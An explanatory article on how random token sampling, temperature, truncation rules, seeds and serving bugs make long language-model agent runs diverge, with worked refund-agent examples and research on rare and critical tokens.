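# Rare tokens and the compounding of sampling randomness in long AI agent runs

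## How a language-model agent turns random choices into actions

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model act through tools, such as a database search, a file editor or a payment system. The model produces only text, one token at a time (a token is often a word or part of a word). In most agents, a random draw determines each token. Software around the model reads the text and carries out the action it describes.

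A different random draw usually changes only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can change which action an agent takes, and every later action then starts from a changed situation. Discussions of this danger often fail to distinguish several events: the model produces a very improbable token, two attempts at the same task come out differently, the agent makes a mistake, and the mistake does severe damage. Each event has its own probability, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

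### From scores to a token

Suppose a customer-support agent can look up an order, issue a refund or escalate the case to a human. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, works through nearly the same example, and the scores used here come from it. When a customer asks for a refund, the software assembles a context containing the customer's message, the company's instructions, the list of tools and perhaps the refund policy. The model has only this context to work from.

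From this context the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. The exponential makes every term positive, so even a token with a very low score has a small probability, unless the software removes the least likely tokens before the draw.

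To keep the arithmetic small, Hydari and Iqbal cut the vocabulary to four candidates and treat each as a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating 1.35, asking the customer to clarify 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The same four scores give quite different probabilities at different temperatures:

| First action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
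| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Changing the temperature affects the probabilities of unlikely options proportionally more than those of likely ones. When the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, the probability of the lookup falls by about half, while the denial becomes about a hundred times more likely, going from roughly one draw in 1,260 to one in 13.

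The decoder, the procedure that picks the next token, then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It gives each token a range as wide as its probability and picks the token whose range contains the number. At temperature 1, lookup covers 0 to 0.637, escalation 0.637 to 0.839, clarification 0.839 to 0.981, and denial the rest, so a draw of 0.64 instead of 0.63 changes the choice from lookup to escalation. The decoder appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes new scores for the next token from that longer context, so each draw affects the input to all later ones.

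The number of possible texts grows very fast with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens. As a result, any particular long text is very improbable, even if every token in it is likely. A thousand tokens at probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The low probability of a whole run therefore doesn't indicate that anything unusual happened in it.

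### From a token to an action

Suppose the random draw selects the lookup. The model then writes a short structured command, such as `{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`. The surrounding software parses the command, queries the order database and adds the record to the context. If the record shows that the parcel arrived broken, the model will probably give the refund tool a high score the next time it runs and refund the customer.

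If the random number had been slightly larger, the command would have been `{"tool": "escalate_case", "arguments": {"reason": "refund dispute"}}`. The case would have gone into a human's queue, and the order record would never have entered the context. Real tokenizers split a name like `lookup_order` into several pieces, so the two runs would diverge at the first piece that differs. The difference in text can be much subtler. Hydari and Iqbal also imagine a data-analysis agent that writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. Both queries are valid, and each returns a plausible table.

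One cycle of producing text, acting and receiving an observation is a *step*, and one execution of the whole task is a *run*. Hydari and Iqbal write the step as a chain:

$$S_r \rightarrow Y_r \rightarrow A_r \rightarrow O_r \rightarrow S_{r+1}$$

The state $S_r$ includes the goal, the conversation so far, stored material, the available tools and the environment. Given this state, the model generates an output $Y_r$, which is parsed into an action $A_r$. The action leads to an observation $O_r$ and the next state. The inner loop adds one token at a time to the text, and the outer loop adds each action and its result to the state.

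Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either produces a final message or requests a tool call, in which case the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the agent returns control to the user. Bolin notes that the old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one. The server can therefore reuse earlier computation, but a token drawn early in the run also normally stays in the prompt at every later step.

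When the conversation passes a set length, Codex *compacts* it, replacing the accumulated input with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened. In an early version, the model wrote a summary for this purpose, so the replacement context also came from token generation. The summary might omit an early error, or keep it without the surrounding evidence.

### Why two runs of the same task differ

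Random token sampling is the only source of variation that designers add on purpose. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this "intentional randomness" from "implementation randomness", which comes from the system that runs the model and remains when sampling is off.

Hardware can affect which token is chosen because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. A server usually processes one customer's request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can change that order. The scores then shift slightly, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, so even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on token probabilities was significant between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This numerical noise therefore mostly affects choices between plausible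 options. In the refund example, the probabilities of the lookup and the escalation fall in the sensitive range, but the probability of the denial does not.

Unexpected tokens can also come from faults in the serving software. In August 2025 a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, according to a condensed copy of the company's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors appeared in code. InfoQ (2025) reported that the fault affected requests to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 over four days, and to Sonnet 4 for about a week. The random draw was working normally, but the probabilities were corrupted. A user who saw a stray Thai character might reasonably have mistaken it for a one-in-a-million draw.

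The context can also change without anyone noticing. The support agent might retrieve a different passage of the refund policy, or carry over a memory from an earlier conversation. Bolin mentions a bug in which Codex listed certain external tools in an inconsistent order. The team treated it as a performance problem because it prevented the reuse of earlier computation, but it also meant the model received different text for what looked like the same request.

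Finally, the environment can change, as when the warehouse updates the order, a payment service times out, or the customer answers the same question differently. Hydari and Iqbal divide the sources of variation more finely, with a separate layer for the software that parses outputs, retries failed calls and applies guardrails. They recommend logging the constructed context, the parsed action, the tool result and any retries, since the final answer alone often doesn't show where the variation entered. Without such a log, deciding whether sampling caused a bad run is mostly guesswork.

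### What a random seed reproduces

A decoder usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same stream, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that demonstrates this. It loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and gives each its own generator with the same seed. Each copy then writes 40 tokens at temperature 0.8, drawing each one from the 50 most likely candidates. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two sequences should be identical.

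By induction, two copies of an agent that start with the same context and the same stream of random numbers produce the same tokens. Equal contexts give equal probabilities, the same probabilities and random number give the same token, and appending that token to both contexts keeps them equal. The argument fails as soon as one of these equalities fails. If one copy draws a single extra random number, the two streams are misaligned from then on, and repeating the same visible prompt will not realign them.

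Commercial services don't guarantee that a fixed seed will reproduce the same output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when developers set a seed. OpenAI also provides a fingerprint, which it changes when it updates the model's weights or its server configuration. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a best effort. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that requests allowing longer outputs are generally less deterministic. This would be expected if a single flipped token alters everything after it, because a longer output has more places where a token can flip.

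Fixing the seed does not stop the order database from changing. If the parcel's status changes between two runs, the model reads a different tool result and computes different probabilities, so the same random number may select a different token. Replaying a run faithfully requires recorded tool results as well as the seed.

Agent developers have lost most of these controls on some of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove temperature settings and requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Tool calls with that model must go through OpenAI's Responses interface. According to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, that interface has no seed setting. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release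 notes* say that the setting can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. These models presumably still choose tokens at random, using settings chosen by the vendor, but a developer using GPT-6 Astra cannot change those settings or see how improbable a given token was.

### Rare, divergent, mistaken, catastrophic

A *rare token* is one that the model gives very low probability in its context, though there is no agreed cutoff. The denial might qualify at temperature 0.5, where its probability is 1 in 1,260, but the escalation, with a probability of 0.202, clearly does not.

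A *divergent run* is one whose trajectory, the full sequence of text, actions and observations, differs from that of another run of the same task. If an engineer replays a run under matched conditions, with the same seed and recorded tool results, any rare token appears in both runs and they do not diverge. Without such a replay, a rare token nearly always makes two runs diverge. Most divergence, however, comes from choices between likely options. In the refund example at temperature 1, two independent runs choose different first actions about 53% of the time, and the unlikely denial is one of the two actions in about 7% of those cases.

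A *mistaken run* contains at least one step that was wrong given the evidence available at that point. Two runs can diverge without either being mistaken. For instance, one might look up the order straight away while the other first asks the customer which item was damaged, and both might then pay the correct refund. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that anyone running a business process should check whether the runs differ in properties that matter to the process. Runs can also share a mistake, as when an agent misreads the refund policy and makes the same wrong decision every time. A mistaken run may still end well, which is called *recovery*. For example, the human who receives a needless escalation might send it back, and the agent might then pay the refund.

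A *tail event* is an outcome too rare per run for ordinary testing to show reliably. Many mistakes are common enough for testing to find. If the agent wrongly denies one valid request in twenty, a hundred test runs will show about five cases. But if it pays the same refund twice in one run out of 100,000, a thousand test runs have only about a 1% chance of showing the fault at all, while a company that handles a million requests a month can expect about ten double payments.

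The double payment is a tail event but not a *catastrophic outcome*, which is a severe outcome that nobody can undo. The company can recover the money or write it off. Deleting the only copy of the order database would be catastrophic, if the agent had permission to modify it. Such a deletion need not involve a rare token or even be a rare outcome. If a clean-up instruction named the wrong directory, an agent might delete the records in nearly every run, using the most likely token at each position in the command.

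## Rare tokens and how often they are drawn

Because the softmax function makes every term positive, even an absurd continuation keeps some chance of selection. Training stops that chance from shrinking to nothing. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and its penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training pushes the model to leave a little probability everywhere. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

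$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)\, Q$$

Here $P_{\text{true}}$ is the distribution of real text, $Q$ spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. This idealized mixture explains why a model that predicts very well still gives a small probability to each of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

Software can accidentally make some rare tokens impossible to draw. A random number generator that returns 24-bit fractions can return only about 16.8 million different values. If a token's range between 0 and 1 is a billionth wide, probably none of those values falls inside it, in which case the decoder can never draw the token. The calculations below assume exact arithmetic.

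### How small chances add up

Let $p$ be the probability that one draw produces some event of interest, and $n$ the number of tokens in a run. A single draw avoids the event with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is the same at every position, whatever came before, all $n$ draws avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. The expected number of occurrences is $np$.

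Suppose the tail tokens together hold 0.1% of the probability at each position. The chance of drawing at least one of them is 9.5% in 100 tokens, 63% in 1,000 and 99.995% in 10,000. A 10,000-token run contains ten tail draws on average. These draws aren't necessarily mistakes, since an unusual word can be a good choice.

A particular harmful token is drawn much less often than tail tokens as a whole. If 50,000 tail tokens equally share a total probability of 0.1%, each has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and a run of 10,000 tokens has a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing that particular token.

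Even a very improbable token can be drawn many times in a large deployment. If a harmful draw has a probability of one in a billion per token, a run of a million tokens has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. A company that does 100,000 such runs generates 10¹¹ tokens and should expect about 100 occurrences. If the runs are independent, the count will usually fall between 80 and 120, and the chance of no occurrence is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. These draws may cause far fewer than 100 accidents, because the software might reject the command, the model might correct itself in the next sentence, or the agent might lack the necessary permission.

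The expected count is the sum of the probabilities at all positions, so it depends only on their average, and $p$ need not be constant. An average of one in a billion could mean that every position carries exactly that risk, or that one position in each million-token run carries a risk of one in a thousand and the others carry none. Both give 100 expected occurrences. The second case seems closer to how agents work, because a token that begins a deletion command has almost no chance of being drawn in the middle of an English sentence and a much higher one where the agent is writing a shell command. The risk is also much easier to find in that case. About 3,000 samples at the risky position would produce the token at least once with 95% probability, whereas 3,000 samples at randomly chosen positions would almost certainly miss it.

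The average may also drift during a run. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading the results over several turns. Low-probability tokens were more common in later turns. In one run they plotted, the model's tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, low-probability stretches appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. They argue that the code interpreter's output looks unlike the text the model learned from, which makes the model's next tokens more erratic, and that those tokens then become input for the following turn. These were base models, without the usual training to follow instructions, so a finished product may well be steadier.

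*AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning tasks, found nearly the opposite. For Qwen and Gemma models, entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) often fell after tool feedback, whether or not the run ended with a correct answer. But the calculation used only the most probable candidates at each position, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, so it could not detect a change in the tail's total probability. It is unclear whether the tail grows during a current agent's run, so an estimate that multiplies one value of $p$ by the number of tokens could be too high or too low.

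### Temperature and the odds against a token

Dividing every score by the temperature $T$ changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities in a simple way:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{(z_a-z_b)/T} = \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)_{T=1}^{1/T}$$

If one token is 900 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 810,000 times as likely (900²) at temperature 0.5 and about 93 times as likely (900^(2/3)) at temperature 1.5.

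When the temperature rises, the odds between two tokens understate how much probability the tail gains, because thousands of unlikely tokens gain at once. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model completing a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%, and all tokens below the top six share about 0.1%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, and the share of those lower tokens grows to about 46%. The odds of "light" against the runner-up, "sunlight", fall only from about 76:1 to about 4:1.

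Few deployed systems run near temperature 3. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) gives typical defaults as 0.6 to 1.0. La Rosa tested thirteen fairly small open-weight models on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which starts from the same base model, lost 19.

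In the six fragile models, accuracy fell because more answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion, while the share of completed but wrong answers did not rise. For three of the six, the finished answers at temperature 1.3 were about as accurate as when the model always took the most probable token. So in this experiment, too many tail draws led to visible gibberish far more than to plausible errors. Gibberish would be comparatively easy to catch in an agent, since the software usually can't parse it into a tool call. This finding doesn't extend to a single tail draw at an ordinary temperature, and a test of 50 questions is too small to measure events that happen once in a billion tokens.

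### Four rules for cutting the tail

Truncation sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. Suppose the support agent has read a record showing that the parcel arrived broken and is writing a note that begins "The parcel arrived". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token | Before truncation | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.05 | P-less |
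|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.455 | 0.563 |
| broken | 0.35 | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.354 | 0.438 |
| late | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0 |
| cracked | 0.06 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0 |
| smashed | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With *k* set to 3, the decoder keeps "damaged", "broken" and "late", whose probabilities total 0.90, and divides each probability by 0.90.

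Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps a fixed share of the probability instead. The decoder goes down the ranking and adds up probabilities until the total reaches *p*. With *p* = 0.95, the running total here is 0.45, 0.80, 0.90 and then 0.96, so "cracked" is the last token it keeps. The number of tokens it keeps depends on how the probability is spread, and when the probabilities are nearly equal, it can keep hundreds of tokens that are each very improbable.

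Min-p drops every token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the highest token probability. The fraction is usually between 0.05 and 0.1. In the example, a fraction of 0.05 sets the threshold at 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, so min-p drops only "purple".

P-less sampling has no setting to choose. Its threshold, defined in *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025), is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws would pick the same token. For these six tokens the threshold is about 0.34, and only "damaged" and "broken" reach it. Tan and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a random draw picks the correct token, if the model's own probabilities are the best available estimate of what is correct. When the model is confidently wrong, the threshold will therefore keep the wrong token and exclude the correct one.

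"Late" is false here, since the record shows a broken parcel. Top-k raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.111 by removing other words. P-less removes "late", but it also removes "cracked" and "smashed", which are acceptable. No cutoff on this ranking could keep all four correct words and exclude "late".

The order in which software applies temperature and truncation affects which tokens top-p and min-p keep. It doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature never changes the ranking. If the decoder first raises the temperature to 2, the six probabilities become much more even, and min-p at 0.05 keeps all six tokens, including "purple". If it truncates first, min-p removes "purple" at any temperature. The widely used program llama.cpp truncates first by default. When La Rosa compared the two orders on seven of the models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, accuracy changed by at most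 4 points.

Whether truncation improves answers depends on how much sampling from the tail was harming them. La Rosa tested four truncation rules, including top-k, top-p and min-p but not p-less. In the models whose accuracy held up, none of the four beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. In the fragile models at 1.3, every rule helped, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

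The case for min-p is weaker than it first looked. Nguyen and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B at temperature 3 scored 24.6% on the science test GPQA with min-p, against 0.9% without truncation. But GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. On grade-school arithmetic, the same model scored zero at that temperature even with min-p. La Rosa also cites a reanalysis in which Schaeffer and colleagues tuned all the rules equally hard and found min-p's gains indistinguishable from those of the other rules.

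### Valid tokens in the tail

The case for truncation goes back to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p. When the researchers sampled from GPT-2 without truncation, a story about unicorns in the Andes drifted into "Bolivian Cavalleros" and an unexplained "Lunch, marge." They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of candidate tokens that were individually unlikely but together came up too often. Top-p relied on the acceptable tokens being ranked highest.

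Top-p sampling can cut plausible tokens when one token is very likely. Hewitt and colleagues pointed out that after the words "My name", GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 kept only "is" and cut "was". They proposed an absolute floor, which keeps any token whose probability exceeds a small fixed number such as 0.0003, however likely the top token is.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on a larger scale. They ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and counted how often truncation would have excluded the writer's actual next token. Top-k with *k* = 10 excluded about 18% of these tokens, while *k* = 50 and top-p at 0.9 each excluded about 8%. An absolute probability floor of 0.0003 excluded about 4%, even though it kept fewer than half as many candidates on average as top-p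 at 0.95.

The share of human tokens that a rule excluded was close to the share of probability that it removed. Top-p at 0.95, for example, removed 4% of the probability on average and excluded 4.7% of the human choices. Overall, people picked improbable tokens about as often as the models predicted. Errors in opposite directions could still cancel out in the average, and a story allows much more freedom of word choice than a database query does. Even so, low probability is a poor guide to whether a token is wrong.

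More recently, in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found good and bad tokens mixed together far down the ranking. They took the start of a text, tried different next tokens, and let the model finish each version with its most probable tokens. Another model then judged whether the result was acceptable. In a story-writing task with Qwen3.5-35B, they moved the cutoff from the top of the ranking down to position 80,000. Invalid tokens appeared just below the top, and valid ones kept appearing very far down. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. For a programming problem, correct and incorrect complete solutions were also mixed together when ranked by probability.

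The labels are approximate, because a token that leads to a bad continuation along one path might lead to a good one along another. Valid and invalid tokens are also not always mixed together in the ranking. When the model had to name a random US state, all the valid tokens ranked above the invalid ones. The model separated them less well when the answer had to satisfy a joint constraint, such as a series of digits with a given sum.

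Banayeeanzade and colleagues also proved that the losses compound. Call a position hard if any cutoff that keeps the local loss of precision (the share of retained tokens that are valid) below $\eta$ must cause a loss of at least $\rho$ in recall (the share of valid continuations still reachable), with both losses on a logarithmic scale. If a text has $m$ hard positions and the complete text must be valid with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

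$$\text{recall} \le \exp\!\left(-\rho\left(m-\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right)$$

whenever the inner bracket is positive. Suppose that at 100 positions, keeping invalid tokens to about 1% of the retained set means losing about 5% of the valid continuations. If 90% of complete texts must be valid, at most about 1% of all the valid texts remain reachable. The theorem assumes that the decoder picks uniformly among the tokens it keeps. A real decoder favors the probable ones and will draw the invalid tokens near the cutoff much less often, so in practice the trade-off is probably milder.

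Losing 99% of the valid texts would matter more for a novel than for a refund note. A support agent needs only one correct note, so a strict cutoff may be well worth the lost variety. A bigger problem is that some invalid tokens rank above the cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't remove them.

### Harmful sequences made of likely tokens

Truncation tests each token on its own, but an action usually takes many tokens. Suppose the agent should refund $50 and has written `"amount": 50` in its command. The next token could be a closing brace, with probability 0.90, or another zero, with probability 0.06, which would make the refund $500. Top-k with *k* = 3, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 would all keep the extra zero, while p-less would cut it. But if the agent had misread the order total as $500, the extra zero would be the most probable token, and all four rules would keep it.

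Truncation can make a harmful sequence more likely if it cuts none of the sequence's tokens. A rule that keeps a share $Z$ of the probability at some position divides each surviving token's probability by $Z$. If a harmful command has 20 tokens that all survive, and $Z = 0.96$ at each position, the command becomes $1/0.96^{20}$, or about 2.3, times as likely. Harmless sequences that survive also become more likely, and the added probability comes from sequences that contain a cut token.

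An agent can also usually write a harmful action in several ways. It can delete a file with a shell command, a line of Python or a call to a storage service, so a cutoff that blocks one of these leaves the others available. Tokens are often pieces of words, and a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Shorter tokens are more likely* notes that a short token carries the combined probability of every word it could begin. A rare word can therefore start with a common piece that passes any cutoff, and its remaining pieces may then be quite probable.

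Truncation makes accidents that require an improbable token less frequent. A top-p threshold of 0.999 removes at most 0.1% of the probability at each position, about as much as the tail in the first calculation above, and would prevent most of the ten tail draws expected in that 10,000-token run. Some tokens are *critical*, meaning that choosing them substantially changes how the run is likely to end. Truncation usually does not remove a critical token with a probability of 0.1 or 0.4.

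### When a fault made rare tokens likely

This arithmetic assumes that the model's probabilities are correct and that the decoder applies them properly. During the faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, either the probabilities were wrong or the decoder misapplied them. Truncation didn't stop one misconfiguration from putting Thai characters into English answers, because a token with a falsely high probability passes every cutoff.

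According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, another fault in the same weeks affected the truncation step. Anthropic's servers used top-p, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. On Google's TPU chips, a fast approximate operation picked out the most probable tokens. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the operations to 32-bit. Different parts of the system could then rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out.

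Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug in the approximate operation. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Losing the top token does the most damage when its probability is highest. In the rainbow example at temperature 1, removing "light" would raise "sunlight" from 1.3% to about 76%. If the missing token had held 99.9% of the probability, the decoder would always choose from the remaining 0.1%. A token that should appear once in thousands of draws could then appear nearly every time the fault occurred at that position.

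The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A separate routing fault, which at its worst sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, made the bug even harder to understand.

An operator who sees all the traffic can more easily tell such a fault from bad luck than a single user can. If a stray Thai token is expected once in a billion tokens and the service generates a billion tokens a day, one case a day is unremarkable. Twenty cases in a day would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ if the draws were independent and the stated rate were correct, so it would be far more reasonable to suspect the software. Strange behavior can also arise outside token generation. In a later incident, Anthropic traced forgetfulness and odd tool choices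 in its coding agent, Claude Code, to a bug that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from the context.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes," according to a company explanation that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. A model that draws a wrong token and then corrects the mistake can still reach the right answer, so a large rise in bad tokens may barely change the results of a test that scores only final answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page on the company's status site, lists the problem as resolved on September 17. By then Anthropic had replaced the approximate operation with an exact one. It also added checks for unexpected characters when it deploys new software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously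 on the systems that serve customers.

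## How one different token changes the rest of a run

Two runs of the same task *diverge* at the first position where their texts differ. A token is *critical* if it substantially changes the probability of the final outcome. The token where two runs diverge may not be critical, so comparing them is not enough to find a critical token.

### Measuring the effect of a token

The usual method is to stop a run at some position, let the model finish it many times with fresh random draws, and count how many succeed. Doing this just before and just after a token shows how much the token changed the chance of success.

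The success probability before a choice is the average of the success probabilities after each option, weighted by how likely each option is. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, states this as

$$h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the run, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of option $a$, and $q(s,a)$ is the chance of success once the agent has taken it. The table applies the formula to the refund agent at temperature 1, using invented success rates.

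| First action | Probability | Success rate afterwards | Change (points) | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.637 | 95% | +9.5 | 22% |
| Escalate | 0.202 | 60% | −25.5 | 56% |
| Ask to clarify | 0.142 | 90% | +4.5 | 10% |
| Deny request | 0.019 | 5% | −80.5 | 12% |

Before the choice, the agent has an 85.5% chance of success. The denial lowers that chance by far the most, but it causes only 12% of the failures because the agent rarely chooses it. The escalation is a fairly likely choice and causes more than half of the failures.

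The formula also limits how much harm a likely token can do. The success probability before the draw is an average that already includes the token's own success rate, weighted by its probability $p$, so drawing the token can lower the success probability by at most $1-p$. That limit is one percentage point for a token with probability 0.99 and 99 points for a token with probability 0.01.

Counting how many continuations succeed gives only an estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 9 points with 30 continuations, 6 points with 64 and 1.6 points with 1,000. Each continuation has to run to the end, so sampling $N$ continuations from every position of a text of $T$ tokens means generating about $NT^2/2$ tokens. For 64 continuations and a 10,000-token run, that is 3.2 billion tokens, which helps explain why most of this research uses short answers to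 exam questions.

The measured effect of a step also depends on what the continuations are compared with. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) built a chain of four steps. The second step retrieves information, the fourth acts on it, and the first and third have no effect. Mahale took a run with a perfect score of 1 and redrew the first step and everything after it, and the average score fell to 0.5. Redrawing from the retrieval onwards also gave 0.5. The first step therefore looked just as important as the retrieval, because redrawing the first step also redrew the retrieval.

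Comparing the average scores before and after each step avoids this error. In Mahale's chain, the expected score is 0.5 before and after the useless first step. It rises to 0.95 after the good retrieval, stays there through the third step, and reaches 1 after the final action. Mahale instead reuses the original random numbers for the later steps. The useless steps then have an effect of exactly zero, but so does the retrieval in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through the fourth step cancel out.

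### Are critical tokens usually rare?

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the term "forking token" in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They took answers that GPT-3.5 had written by always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. In a question about an American actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common result until the model wrote the name Mia Sara partway through its reasoning. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. Some forks were less obvious, as in an arithmetic problem where the most common final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

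*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with larger samples, found fewer sudden changes. It used 200 continuations per option, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The mix of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly at most positions, with a few abrupt changes in between. Much of the jumpiness in smaller samples was noise. The study tested two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, so longer tasks might look different.

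In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that made mathematical solutions fail. They ran 64 continuations from every position in 1,610 solutions by seven small models. They called a token a cliff if the success rate fell after it by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, which meant a fall of at least 18 points. They found 709 cliffs, including a "7" that Llama-3.1-8B wrote while factoring 1,092, where the correct factor was 3.

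Ko and colleagues checked that these tokens mattered by generating new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it.

Depending on the model, 38% to 82% of the cliffs were the most probable token at that position. The other 18% to 62% were less probable tokens drawn where the model was uncertain, though such tokens made up only 3% to 5% of all tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced 17 of these less probable tokens with the most probable one, and the success rate rose in 15 cases.

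Some of the other cliffs are probably not real. Between 9% and 48% of them, depending on the model, were at tokens the model gave a probability above 0.99. As shown above, such a token can't lower the success rate by more than one point, so a measured fall of 18 points is most likely noise. When the true success rate is 50% on both sides of a token, the test reports a cliff about 0.3% of the time, and a solution can have hundreds of positions. Qwen3-4B had many cliffs at these near-certain tokens. On the grade-school problems, its new continuations succeeded 38% of the time when started before the cliff and 36% when started after it, but this result comes from only four solutions.

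Most of the remaining cliffs came from positions where the model was choosing between several plausible tokens. Neither group could say much about very rare tokens, because Bigelow and colleagues skipped every alternative below 5% probability, and Ko and colleagues used each developer's recommended truncation settings, such as top-p at 0.8, which removed most of the tail.

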